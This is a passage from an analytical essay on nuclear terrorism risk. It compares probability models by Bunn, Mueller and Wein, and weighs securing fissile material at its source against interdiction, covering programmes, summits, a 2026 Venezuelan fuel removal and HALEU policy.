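Bribery doubles the share of attempts that succeed, to about 5.4 percent. More than half of the successful attempts involve bribery, although only a tenth of all attempts do.

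Bribery also changes which layer is most worth improving. If one of the two layers that the official controls stopped 90 percent of attempts instead of 70, the share getting through would fall to 3.8 percent. The same improvement to the third layer would reduce it to 1.8 percent. Even if the official's two layers stopped every attempt when the official had not been bribed, 3 percent of all attempts would still succeed.

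### A model of repeated attempts

Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) applied the product rule to a whole terrorist plot. It assumed that a few capable groups make a limited number of attempts. Some earlier models had made the risk proportional to the number of sites or the quantity of material, which Bunn thought unrealistic because a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than one with enough for ten.

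Each attempt takes one of four routes: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on the black market, or supply by a government. Let *c* be the chance that a group chooses a given route and *s* the chance that it gets the material that way. Let *w* be the chance that it then builds a working device, and *d* the chance that it delivers and detonates it. The probability that one attempt ends in a nuclear attack is:

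*P* = (*c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₂*s*₂ + *c*₃*s*₃ + *c*₄*s*₄) × *w* × *d*

If there are *N* groups and each has a probability *a* of making an attempt in a given year, the expected number of attempts is *A* = *N* × *a*. The probability of an attack that year is 1 − (1 − *P*)ᴬ.

In Bunn's numerical example there are two groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in any year, so *A* is 0.6. With his other values:

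*P* = (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05) × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

The yearly risk is therefore 1 − 0.944⁰·⁶, or 3.4 percent, and the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.966¹⁰, or 29 percent. He put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is about $1.17 trillion per decade. Even a 1 percent risk over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion.

The table matches each parameter to the layers that could reduce it. The last column gives the ten-year risk, calculated with the same formula, if that parameter alone were halved.

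| Parameter | Value | Layers that could reduce it | Ten-year risk if halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 2 | Police and intelligence work | 16% |
| Yearly chance of an attempt by each group | 0.3 | Any layer that makes success look unlikely | 16% |
| Success of theft by outsiders | 0.2 | Guards, barriers, removal of material | 27% |
| Success of theft by insiders | 0.3 | Vetting, exit searches, accounting, removal of material | 23% |
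| Success of black-market purchase | 0.2 | Site security, stings, informants, border detectors | 25% |
| Success of acquisition from a government | 0.05 | Threat of retaliation, nuclear forensics | 29% |
| Building a working device | 0.4 | Intelligence work, border detectors on the way to the workshop | 16% |
| Delivery and detonation | 0.7 | Border detectors, police, emergency search teams | 16% |

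Every plot needs a group, an attempt, a working device and a delivery, so halving any of those nearly halves the risk. Halving the chance of success on one of the four routes to nuclear material has less effect, because the other three remain available. But better site security affects several routes at once. Bunn assumed that upgrades would halve the success rate of both kinds of theft, cut black-market success by 40 percent because less stolen material would reach the market, and deter a fifth of attempts. Under these assumptions, the ten-year risk would fall to 14 percent.

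He also considered a counterterrorism policy that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed. He reported that this would reduce the risk to 9.4 percent, but he had applied the 40 percent cut to the yearly risk of 0.034 instead of the risk per attempt of 0.056. The correct figure is about 15 percent, so the two policies are almost equally effective in his example.

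Bunn invited readers to substitute their own numbers, and some of his may be too high. He knew of only three to six attempts to acquire a weapon or material in the previous fifteen years. For two groups, that means a 10 to 20 percent chance per year that each would make an attempt, and he chose 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. If he had counted only the known attempts, the ten-year risk would be 11 to 21 percent. He also conceded that a 20 percent chance of buying real material on the black market might seem too high, given how often sellers had tried to pass off worthless goods.

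The model's yearly risk of 3.4 percent implies about a 50 percent chance of no attack in twenty years, so the absence of an attack since 2006 is only weak evidence that the true risk was lower.

### Twenty hurdles

Mueller, who considers a terrorist bomb extremely unlikely, also used the product rule but got a very different answer. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he calculated the chance that a group would clear 20 obstacles in a row, such as finding insiders who will neither cheat nor betray it, moving the material across borders, and assembling a skilled team whose absence from normal life nobody notices. If the group has a 50 percent chance at each obstacle, which Mueller considers generous, its chance of clearing all 20 is (1/2)²⁰, or slightly less than one in a million. If its chance at each is one in three, its overall chance is about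 one in 3.5 billion.

Much of the difference comes from how many steps the two men divide the plot into. Bunn's calculation has only three: getting the material (0.2 across all routes), building the device (0.4) and delivering it (0.7), which multiply to 5.6 percent. To get the same result from 20 hurdles, a group would need about an 87 percent chance at each. It is hard to see how anyone could establish whether a group's chance of keeping its technicians' absence secret is 50 percent or 87 percent, yet using 87 instead of 50 at all 20 hurdles multiplies the overall probability of success by nearly 60,000.

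The hurdles are probably not independent either. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each is the chance that a group clears a hurdle after clearing all the earlier ones, and a group that has got that far is likely to be unusually capable. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a 50 percent chance at each hurdle, and the other, which is well run, has a 90 percent chance. The average chance at the first hurdle is close to 50 percent, but a randomly chosen group has about a 1 in 820 chance of clearing all 20. That is more than a thousand times Mueller's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the well-run group. Bunn's formula lets the values differ between groups, but his example gives every group the same values.

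Mueller's odds are for a single attempt. With six attempts in ten years, the rate in Bunn's example, the chance of at least one success would still be only about 1 in 175,000. Being able to retry individual hurdles, for instance by approaching a second insider after the first refuses, would raise the chance much more. With two independent tries at every hurdle, the chance of clearing each one rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the overall chance rises to about 1 in 315. Mueller's view that any confederate could betray the group is a reason to doubt that it would often get a second try. Neither calculation includes what a group might learn from a failure.

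When the yearly risk is larger, it adds up to a high chance of an attack over decades. The investor Warren Buffett, whose companies sell reinsurance, concluded that nuclear terrorism was virtually inevitable and would not let them insure against it, according to NDU Press (2018). If the yearly risk is 10 percent, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is more than 99 percent. With Bunn's 3.4 percent, it is 82 percent. Both figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant, whatever governments and terrorists do.

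Bunn and Mueller also disagree about how terrorists would respond to the difficulty. Bunn warned that they might react to better guards by recruiting more people, buying better weapons and improving their tactics. Mueller expects them to see the obstacles and choose something easier. He cites a memo on an al-Qaeda laptop seized in Pakistan in 2004, which advised members to use what was available rather than waste time on what was out of reach. Mueller may well be right about most groups, but a group that overestimates its chances could try anyway.

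### An 11-layer inspection system for containers

A model of a single stage can use better evidence, because engineers can test a detector and count the lorries in a queue. Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, modelled the inspection of sea containers bound for the United States as a system of 11 layers. Three layers come before any test: a scheme that certifies trusted shippers, a mechanical seal on each container, and software that looks for suspicious shipping documents. The other eight are four tests that inspectors can carry out at both the foreign port and the American one: neutron detection, gamma-ray detection, radiography, and a search in which a team of five opens the container.

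In the model, the government decides which containers to test and where, how sensitive to make each test, and how many machines and search teams to pay for. The smugglers then decide how heavily to shield their weapon, what size of container to put it in, and whether to use a certified shipper. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it and responds. Wein and colleagues used a computer to search for the plan with the highest chance of detection against the smugglers' best response.

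The plan had to stay within an annual budget without holding up trade. At the foreign port, 99 percent of containers had to clear inspection within six hours, and at the American port, 95 percent had to clear it within four hours. These limits make thorough inspection expensive. A container passes a radiation portal in about five seconds, but radiography takes three minutes on average and a search by hand takes an hour.

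American policy at the time did badly in the model because inspectors tested only the 2 to 3 percent of containers that the software flagged. Wein and colleagues assumed a 5 percent chance that someone would notice a tampered seal and a 5 percent chance that the software would flag a container holding a weapon. Even if the tests on flagged containers never failed, the chance of stopping a weapon sent through an uncertified shipper would be at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent. For a certified shipper, the software could not help, but the certification scheme had a 20 percent chance of exposing the plot, so the limit was 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24 percent. Better detectors could not raise either limit, since the weapon would probably never go through one.

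Wein and colleagues recommended that inspectors also test containers the software classifies as trusted, and open any container that radiography cannot penetrate. Achieving a detection probability of at least 90 percent would cost roughly $2 billion a year with inspections at American ports, or $11 billion at foreign ports. Foreign inspection costs more because it involves three times as many terminals, many of which work three shifts a day instead of two. They still preferred to do most testing abroad, because terrorists could detonate a bomb in an American port before anyone inspected it. Hand searches accounted for much of the cost, and more powerful X-ray machines could roughly halve the total by making many of these searches unnecessary.

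American ports have since installed enough portal monitors to screen most containers, so the limit of about 10 percent no longer applies. In the model, though, the monitors help mainly against lightly shielded plutonium, and radiography and searches would still pose a greater risk to a well-prepared smuggler.

The figure of 90 percent is probably optimistic. Wein and colleagues assumed that the person checking an X-ray or gamma-ray image would notice any suspicious object visible in it. But when ABC News shipped a piece of depleted uranium to test the system, the analyst missed it, although it was plain in the image on a second look. The results also depend heavily on the seals. With a hypothetical $100 electronic seal that revealed tampering 95 percent of the time, the model gave at least 95 percent detection for $200 million a year, without any tests at the ports. That result follows almost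 entirely from the assumed quality of the seal, and the researchers warned that sophisticated terrorists would probably learn to defeat it.

### A decision tree for portal monitors

Bakir and von Winterfeldt (2011), in *Is Better Nuclear Weapon Detection Capability Justified?*, used probabilities to choose between radiation monitors. Of the five options for the United States, one was to stop buying monitors and another was to buy more of the plastic ones. The other three were to buy the more expensive Advanced Spectroscopic Portals and install them everywhere, only for secondary inspections, or for secondary and some primary inspections.

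For each option, a decision tree branches at every uncertain event: whether anyone attempts an attack, whether the weapon is nuclear or a dirty bomb, whether a nuclear weapon contains HEU or plutonium, whether the monitors detect the weapon, and whether it goes off. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch by the cost of the outcome, adds up the results, and then adds the cost of the monitors and their false alarms. The best option has the lowest total.

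Bakir and von Winterfeldt assumed that if the government stopped buying monitors, there would be a 20 percent chance over ten years that someone would try to bring a weapon through an American port of entry, and that three-quarters of attempts would involve dirty bombs. They put the chance of detecting a highly enriched uranium weapon at 25 percent with the monitors already in place, and between 30 and 35 percent with the other options. They described these detection figures as rough judgements.

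With these inputs, the best option was to use the new portals only for secondary inspections, at a total expected cost of about $19.25 billion, compared with $24.22 billion if the government stopped buying monitors. But the top choices were very close. Buying only plastic monitors would cost about $19.7 billion, and the new portals beat that only because Bakir and von Winterfeldt assumed that they would deter 15 percent of attacks and that extra plastic monitors would deter 10 percent. If both deterred 10 percent, the new portals would cost about $20.2 billion, making the plastic monitors the better choice. Bakir and von Winterfeldt concede that nobody can estimate the real deterrent effect.

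Changing other assumptions also reversed the recommendation. Plastic monitors were best if the chance of an attempt was 5 percent, or if the new portals were no better at finding HEU. A much higher risk of a successful nuclear attack favoured the new portals everywhere. The tree would therefore recommend cancelling the new portals, as later happened, if they barely improved detection. The case for buying at least some more monitors was stronger, because stopping was clearly the most expensive option under the original assumptions.

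### Smugglers who choose the weakest route

In Wein and colleagues' model, smugglers can choose a different container but cannot switch to another form of transport. The researchers noted that a fishing boat or private plane might be an alternative, and that those routes would need to be modelled too. Detecting nine-tenths of the weapons in containers is much less useful if smugglers respond by using another route.

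In Bunn's example, groups divide their attempts among four routes in fixed proportions, and the ten-year risk is 29 percent. If they always chose the most promising route, theft by insiders, the risk would be 41 percent. Making black-market purchases harder would then have no effect, because nobody would be trying to buy. Cutting the success rate of insider theft from 30 to 20 percent would bring the risk down to 29 percent. Further cuts would not reduce the risk unless the other routes were also made harder, because groups would switch to theft by outsiders or the black market.

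Against fully informed smugglers, governments should strengthen the weakest route first and stop once another becomes just as easy. But real smugglers know less. Bunn notes that a site's measures against insiders are hard to observe from outside, so a group without an accomplice there might choose badly.

A group may also decide not to try. Suppose it would gain *G* from success, lose *F* from failure, and succeed with probability *s*. It has reason to go ahead only if *s* × *G* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *F*. Wein and colleagues suggested that a detection probability as low as 20 to 40 percent might deter a group. If inspection were the only obstacle, a 40 percent chance of detection would deter only a group whose *F* was more than 1.5 times its *G*, and a 20 percent chance only one whose *F* was more than four times its *G*. The other obstacles in a plot also lower *s*, so a modest detector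 could deter a group that already had doubts.

The threat of retaliation applies mainly to governments that might supply a weapon, since a terrorist group may have no territory to attack. Suppose a government would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it could gain from supplying a weapon. It should refuse if it sees more than a 1 percent chance that investigators would trace the weapon to it, so even imperfect nuclear forensics could deter it. This reasoning fails for a government that expects to fall anyway. According to Bunn, American intelligence agencies thought before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States unless his regime was about to collapse or he wanted revenge.

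American officials have used two more elaborate models of the detection system, one to assess the risk of nuclear and radiological terrorism and the other to assess the system's effectiveness. The National Academies reviewed both. According to CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, von Winterfeldt, who drafted part of the review, then led a project to combine a model of smuggling routes with a model of the chance of interception at each point along the routes. The project aimed to find how to allocate money to detect and deter the most smuggling.

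### What the probabilities rest on

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, argue that nobody can give a meaningful probability for nuclear terrorism. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes. Where there are too few past cases, an expert can still state a degree of belief, guided by how often similar events happen. They argue that for nuclear terrorism even the similar events are too few and too different to guide anyone, so more expertise does not help. For example, Bunn's view of the black market drew on Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which managed to buy the nuclear material. Downes and Hobbs call this kind of risk a virtual risk and compare it to the risk of an alien invasion.

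They point out that published estimates of the yearly risk range from one in three billion (Mueller) to more than one in two, which they attribute to the political scientist Graham Allison. This somewhat overstates the gap, because Mueller's figure is per attempt and Bunn cites Allison's book among estimates for a whole decade. Even after correcting for that, the two estimates would differ by a factor of hundreds of millions.

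Downes and Hobbs also object to the method behind most of the estimates, the event tree, which lays out a plot as a fixed sequence of steps. Engineers use event trees to study reactors, whose pumps and valves fail at fairly steady rates even after someone installs a backup, whereas terrorists change their plans in response to new defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and the number of deaths stayed about the same.

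Event trees can also make the reasoning circular. To say how likely a group is to try the black market, an expert needs to know the group's overall strategy, which is part of what the model is supposed to reveal. In 2008 the US National Research Council made the same criticism of the government's bioterrorism model. A tree also tends to treat all groups alike, although Aum Shinrikyo worked mainly in a rich country with effective police and al-Qaeda often worked in states without effective police.

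Bunn had conceded much of this. He wrote that nobody could calculate the risk reliably, and that the choice of model usually creates more uncertainty than the choice of numbers. He defended his model as a way of making assumptions explicit, so that people can see where they disagree. Downes and Hobbs accept models for that purpose, and suggest that researchers investigate the points of disagreement instead of trying to settle on a total.

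Some results also hold when the guesses change substantially. If the seals and the software in Wein and colleagues' model were each twice as likely to expose a weapon from an uncertified shipper, the old policy of testing only flagged containers would still have stopped at most 19 percent of such weapons. Inspectors could therefore conclude that the policy was a weak defence, even without knowing how likely an attack was.

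Deciding whether to pay for the alternative requires an estimate of the likelihood of an attack, but a rough one may be enough. Raising detection from 10 to 90 percent would stop another eight in ten of the weapons sent by container. If an attack costs $4 trillion, as Bunn assumed, spending $2 billion a year on this would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of an attack by container would otherwise exceed about 1 in 1,800. At $11 billion a year, the chance would have to exceed about 1 in 320. On Bunn's figures, the cheaper programme would pay for itself even if only 2 percent of attacks came by container, while on Mueller's it would be a waste of money. Both thresholds would be higher if smugglers could easily switch to another route.

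## Securing material at its source compared with stopping it in transit

Source security means guarding fissile material where it is held, gathering it into fewer places or removing it altogether. Interdiction means trying to stop the material after thieves have taken it. Governments pay for both, but specialists disagree about how much interdiction is worth. Matthew Bunn and the political scientist Graham Allison have argued for concentrating on the source, while Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, has argued for the later layers of defense.

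### The case for the source

Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, agreed that a defence needs many layers but saw the greatest leverage in the first, securing material at its source. Defenders know where the material is until it is stolen, but once it leaves the building it could be anywhere.

Nuclear material is also held at relatively few sites. The National Academies counted about 85 facilities still using highly enriched uranium in civilian work in 2024, while American ports receive some 50,000 containers a day. The civilian count leaves out military stocks, which occupy many more buildings, especially in Russia. But the owners of those buildings know where they are, whereas nobody has a list of the routes smugglers use.

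Securing material at its source also protects every possible target. Guards at a reactor in Belarus protect New York, Moscow and Mumbai equally, whereas a detector in Newark helps only if the bomb comes through Newark. In his 2004 book on nuclear terrorism, Allison wanted governments to guard weapons and material as securely as the United States guards the gold at Fort Knox, and he thought the problem was large but solvable.

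The drawback of securing material at its source is that thieves can choose among the sites, so strong security at 99 sites does not make up for weak security at one. Bunn wrote that some sites had little more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence.

### Levi's case for the later layers

In his US Senate testimony, *U.S. Efforts to Detect Smuggled Nuclear Weapons*, Levi also ranked source security first, calling it the most powerful tool available. He said governments would need no wider effort against smuggling if they could secure all weapons and material. But he did not think they would ever secure everything, because some material is already missing and some countries will not let outsiders see their sites.

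Levi's main argument is that a plot can fail at many points. He said that 20 independent measures, each with a 10 percent chance of defeating a plot, would together have a 90 percent chance (more exactly, 88 percent, or 1 − 0.9²⁰). Twenty is generous, since his own list has eight kinds of measure, including border controls, intelligence and action against terrorist finance, and one of them only manages the consequences of an attack. Eight measures at 10 percent each would stop 57 percent of plots, and fewer if one bribe or leak defeated several of them.

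His example can also support Bunn's argument. With 20 measures that each have a 10 percent chance of stopping a plot, about 12 percent of plots succeed. If source security were one of the 20 and governments raised its chance to 90 percent, only 1.4 percent would succeed. Raising the other 19 to 20 percent instead would have about the same effect. The choice then depends on whether it is easier to improve one layer greatly or 19 layers slightly, which could differ from country to country. The United States, for example, can act alone to improve its own border security but not to post guards in Pakistan.

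Levi also thought planners tended to design against the wrong enemy, what he called the "Ten-Foot Tall Terrorist", who is resourceful and lucky enough to evade almost anything, when many real groups are much less capable. Less capable groups have to take whatever material they can get. Some of it, such as plutonium or uranium recovered from used reactor fuel, gives off more radiation than the purest HEU. A detector that misses the hardest case may therefore still catch these groups, or persuade them not to try.

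He gave the example of the Mexican border, where he estimated that someone crossing illegally had less than an even chance of getting through on one attempt. But officers often released the people they caught, who could then try again. At 50 percent per attempt, three attempts give an 88 percent chance of success. If officers checked the people they caught with portable detectors, anyone found carrying nuclear material would get only one attempt. Ordinary patrols would still do the catching, but the detectors would reduce the smuggler's chance of success from 88 to 50 percent.

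Levi's most useful proposal was that the United States stockpile detectors and deploy them when a site reports a theft, since most of the cost of running them is labour. This depends on the site noticing the theft. According to Bunn, virtually all known thefts of HEU or plutonium went unnoticed until the material was seized. Better accounting at the source would therefore also make border detectors more useful.

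Bunn and Levi disagree more about the value of a mediocre layer of security than about priorities. Bunn expects capable thieves to find the weakest site and then the weakest border. In 2005, Government Executive's *Efforts to combat nuclear terrorism hindered by porous borders* reported his worry about the thousands of yachts and fishing boats that enter American ports uninspected. Levi expects many groups to lack the information or the nerve to exploit these weak points. Both kinds of group may exist, but a policy that works only against the less capable kind would fail to stop the one most likely to build a bomb.

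### The difficulty of intercepting cargo

People who work on interdiction have often tried to move it closer to the source. After September 2001, the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach paid Sandia National Laboratories $40,000 to study how a nuclear weapon might reach them. Sandia's Charles Massey recommended focusing on the ports where the cargo was loaded. "Once [a nuclear weapon] gets on a ship, you're done," he told Government Executive. About 70 percent of the two ports' cargo came from Hong Kong and Singapore, so they began there.

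The layout of a container ship makes it hard to intercept nuclear material at sea. The National Academies describe containers in stacks ten or more deep, with gaps of 18 to 24 inches between them. Even with good intelligence and legal permission, a boarding party cannot open a particular container at sea. The ship has to go to a port with a crane, and someone has to pay for the delay. More than 100 countries have endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led agreement of 2003 to stop such shipments, but that does not solve this problem.

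American officials screen the paperwork for more than 80 percent of containers before they leave for the United States, but foreign ports scan only a fraction of 1 percent with imaging machines at the officials' request. A study cited by the Academies, based on the movements of more than 900,000 containers at two large ports, found that scanning every container at the gate would be cheaper. Fetching a selected container from a stack for inspection cost about $110, while a $15 charge per container could pay for scanning all of them on arrival. For 50,000 containers a day, that would be about $274 million a year. The charge would not cover the hand searches that made up much of the cost in Wein and colleagues' model, and scanning containers would not detect material smuggled on fishing boats.

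### Upgrades, conversions and removals

The largest programme to secure nuclear material at its source began when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving its material in the care of unpaid guards and failing institutions. The United States started paying to protect it under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, known as Nunn–Lugar after the senators who sponsored it. By 2009, according to Bunn, this and related programmes had greatly improved security at scores of sites in the former Soviet Union and elsewhere, and had removed all the potential bomb material from dozens more. Workers repaired holes in fences and installed exit detectors, which the Luch plant had lacked.

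Security equipment was easier to improve than the conduct of the people guarding the material. The head of security at Seversk, a huge Russian plutonium and HEU plant, described guards who patrolled without ammunition and called them "the most dangerous internal adversaries". In 2008 Russian authorities reportedly arrested a colonel in the troops that guard nuclear sites, for taking bribes to overlook security violations in the closed city of Snezhinsk. Some American programmes had also limited their upgrades to sites with HEU enriched to at least 80 percent, but several thefts, including those at Elektrostal and two of those near Murmansk, involved uranium enriched to between 20 and 36 percent.

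Removing the material avoids such problems. In 1994, in Project Sapphire, American aircraft flew about 600 kilograms of HEU out of a poorly secured plant in Kazakhstan with the Kazakh government's agreement. That is more than 25 times all the seized material that the Salzburg database lists for 1992 to 2013. The HEU went to the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where three activists later cut through the fences. Material could still be stolen from Y-12, but the complex already held far more than a thief would need. Another 600 kilograms therefore barely added to the danger there, and the move left one fewer weak site.

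Converting a reactor to lower-enriched fuel removes the reason for keeping HEU there. Many research reactors built in the 1960s and 1970s ran on HEU because a small core needs a lot of uranium-235 in little space. Fuel enriched to just under 20 percent needs about four and a half times as much uranium as 90 percent fuel to hold the same amount of uranium-235, so engineers had to develop denser fuels. More than 100 research reactors and medical isotope plants have converted or closed, according to an IAEA count reported by the BBC's Bermudez. Bunn counted some 130 research reactors still using HEU in 2009. The Academies counted 85 facilities in 2024, 56 of them in Russia. The lower figure suggests progress, though the two counts may not cover the same things.

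The US National Nuclear Security Administration says that since 1996 it has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries (NNSA (2026)).

### The summits of 2010 to 2016

In April 2009 President Obama promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He invited other leaders to a Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010, and more followed in 2012, 2014 and 2016. Leaders were expected to bring new promises and report on earlier ones, which gave officials deadlines.

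The National Academies list 15 countries that gave up all their weapons-usable nuclear material between 2010 and 2016, the period of the nuclear security summits, or about two a year. In the 18 years before that, 14 countries and Taiwan did so, less than one a year. After the last summit, the list adds only Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018. The Academies credit the summits with speeding up the work, and the dates are consistent with that. But the summits may deserve less credit than the dates suggest, because some governments may have scheduled already planned removals around the summits, and the easiest countries were probably finished by 2016.

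Other summit promises fared worse. In 2016 nearly two dozen countries pledged to reduce their civilian HEU and report how much they had, but by 2024 only two had published figures under that commitment. Nobody can establish whether Obama met his four-year goal because, as Bunn pointed out in 2009, no country or institution had a database of how well each site was protected. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2023 index found that conditions in countries with nuclear facilities or material had deteriorated for the first time in more than a decade, according to NTI's *The Roadmap to Success at the 2024 International Conference on Nuclear Security*.

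South Africa and Belarus still have hundreds of kilograms of HEU that the Academies consider surplus. The South African stock is at Pelindaba, which two armed teams entered in 2007.

### Venezuela, 2026

The RV-1 research reactor near Caracas shut down in 1991. American teams removed its 56 US-supplied fuel assemblies in 1998 and 1999 but left the British-supplied fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). Bermudez reports that, according to the British government, Venezuela first asked in 2017 for that fuel to be removed. The fuel left Venezuela in April 2026, after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January.

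A military convoy drove the fuel 160 kilometres to the coast, and a British ship took it to South Carolina. The NNSA said the team removed it less than six weeks after first visiting the site. Venezuela's transitional government attributed the hurry to an American strike on 3 January that had landed about 50 metres from the old reactor. The foreign minister said the strike had "objectively raised the level of risk", as MercoPress' *US removes 13.5 kilos of highly enriched uranium from Venezuela's RV-1 reactor* (2026) reported.

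The shipment contained 13.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to just above 20 percent, which is about 2.7 kilograms of uranium-235. About nine such stocks would make one significant quantity. The operation cleared a country of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and drew wide news coverage, but the material could have supplied at most part of what a bomb needs. The American Nuclear Society's *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) also mentions a 2022 removal of more than 30 kilograms of HEU by an American and Japanese team.

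Moving the Venezuelan fuel still made sense. Intense radiation makes spent fuel hard to steal, but the radiation fades. After 35 years, more than half of the caesium-137 in the Venezuelan fuel, one of the main sources of its radiation, had decayed. Bunn warned that American rules treated material as self-protecting if it gave off a dose of one sievert per hour at one metre. Laboratory studies had found that thieves could carry such material to a waiting truck without receiving enough radiation to feel sick.

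### The end of cooperation with Russia

The cooperation with Russia depended on a political relationship that did not last. In 2013 Russia let the broad Nunn–Lugar agreement expire, and a narrower one replaced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended some joint nuclear work. Late that year Russian officials said they would refuse American help with security at most of their sites because Russia could pay for the work itself. Russia did not attend the 2016 summit, and it has since left a programme that the Academies describe as very successful, which returned Russian-made HEU from other countries.

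Outsiders know very little about how well Russia has maintained the upgrades. Even during the cooperation, Russian law barred experts from giving their American counterparts detailed assessments of the remaining weaknesses. The Americans could still visit many sites and see whether equipment worked, but they have since lost most of that access. Sensors and cameras wear out, and even in the United States, where public oversight is far greater, a broken camera at Y-12 went unrepaired for months. Russia may have replaced everything on time, but the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that it did, because the Luch plant did not notice when its own material was stolen.

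Levi's point about incomplete source security applies strongly here. The United States spent billions of dollars on sites that it can no longer check. The fences remained when the cooperation ended, but removing HEU from weak sites has proved the more durable investment because that material is no longer there.

### What the two kinds of defence cost

Spending on the two approaches can't be compared cleanly because their budgets overlap. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2008 that the 72 American programmes in the global nuclear detection architecture had cost more than $2.2 billion in fiscal year 2006. But that total included some of the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction work as well as detectors. Where detection was only one part of a programme, officials estimated its share, and their estimates may have been too low.

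The accounts were not much clearer by 2013. Homeland Security's detection office had asked the National Research Council how to measure the architecture's performance. The resulting report, *Performance Metrics for the Global Nuclear Detection Architecture* (2013), found that the architecture had no single budget and no one in charge of the whole. Agencies paid for detection out of money for other missions. Even if a study had shown that money would do more good at a Russian warehouse than at an American port, nobody would have had the authority to move it.

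Eleven years later the National Academies again found that no department led the work on detection and interdiction. In 2026 Congress broke up the Homeland Security office that coordinated this work and gave the portal monitors to Customs and Border Protection, whose officers use them. The change may improve maintenance, but it did not give anyone the authority to weigh the use of monitors against securing material where it is stored.

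Once a team has removed the last HEU from a reactor, nobody has to pay to guard it there again, but a border detector needs officers every day for as long as the threat lasts. This difference favours removal wherever the owner agrees. It is a weaker argument for guarding material at its source, because guards also need paying every year.

### Sites upgraded and risk reduced

Programme managers usually report outputs, such as kilograms removed, sites upgraded or monitors installed. The National Research Council concluded that officials could in principle measure how likely the detection architecture is to detect or deter a smuggler, but not with the goals they had set, which mostly described activities. It recommended combining models with continual tests by teams posing as smugglers.

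Source programmes have the same problem. Suppose that 95 of 100 sites are well run and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of theft a year, while the other five each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of thefts is about 0.06 a year. Halving the risk at 90 of the good sites counts as 90 upgrades but reduces that total by 8 percent, while bringing two of the bad sites up to the standard of the good ones counts as only two upgrades and reduces it by a third. These numbers are invented, but they match Bunn's view that most of the global risk comes from a few sites where security is weak and thieves are capable.

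Weight can mislead in the same way. The 7,350 kilograms that the NNSA counts since 1996 equal about 0.4 percent of the world's HEU and separated plutonium. According to the National Academies, civilian stocks of separated plutonium grew by more than 17,000 kilograms in the few years after 2020, more than twice as much as American teams had dealt with in nearly three decades. But much of what those teams removed came from weakly guarded research sites, while most of the new plutonium is at a few large plants, so the risk may have fallen even as the stock grew.

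A country can be listed as cleared while some of its material is still missing, because a removal team can take only what is still there. Georgia is listed under 2015, though 2 kilograms of HEU from a Georgian research reactor had gone missing years before.

In 2024 the National Academies did not foresee an imminent nuclear terrorist attack, but they found that long-standing measures needed fresh attention. They recommended that the United States treat securing, consolidating and eliminating civilian material as a core national security objective. They noted that no programme is dedicated to consolidating military material internationally, though most of the world's highly enriched uranium is military.

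### Plutonium for reactor companies

The American government may soon increase the number of sites that need the strictest protection. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was going ahead with a plan to give private companies plutonium from dismantled warheads, which they would turn into reactor fuel. According to the summary in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026), it would be the first time the government had made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies.

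The one security argument for the plan is that the United States already has the plutonium and has struggled to dispose of it, and fuel that has been through a reactor is much harder to steal. But the plutonium must first travel to a factory, pass through it in bulk and then travel to the reactor. Each tonne contains 125 significant quantities, and small losses are hardest to detect in this kind of plant. When private companies last held a lot of weapons-usable material, some guarded it very badly, though the rules are far stricter now. Two years before the plan, the Academies advised against using plutonium as fuel in the expanding civilian industry.

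They also criticised a planned reactor experiment in Idaho that would run on HEU from existing stocks. It would be the first new civilian use of HEU in any country for more than ten years, and no official had reviewed how it might affect American efforts to persuade others to give up HEU.

### Uranium just below the limit

Many new reactor designs use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Because it counts as low-enriched, a country can use it and still claim to have no HEU. But HALEU may differ little from HEU, since diluting uranium from just above 20 percent to just below changes it only slightly. The Venezuelan fuel, for example, will become HALEU in South Carolina.

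The protection rules change sharply at 20 percent enrichment. Under the IAEA's recommendations, uranium enriched to less than that never enters Category I, the strictest, whatever the quantity. A tonne of HALEU at 19.75 percent contains almost 200 kilograms of uranium-235, yet the recommendations still call for only the middle level of protection. Bunn used the term "cliffed safeguards" for rules that drop away like this at an arbitrary line.

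The limit has some basis in physics, because a weapon needs much more uranium as enrichment falls. A terrorist group also could not enrich the material further. The limit made most sense when research reactors held a few kilograms each, but new power reactors may need tonnes of HALEU. In 2024 R. Scott Kemp and several other physicists argued in *Science* that HALEU in such quantities could be usable in a weapon without more enrichment. The National Academies want the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to address the security and accounting of HALEU before the new reactors spread.

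### War near nuclear sites

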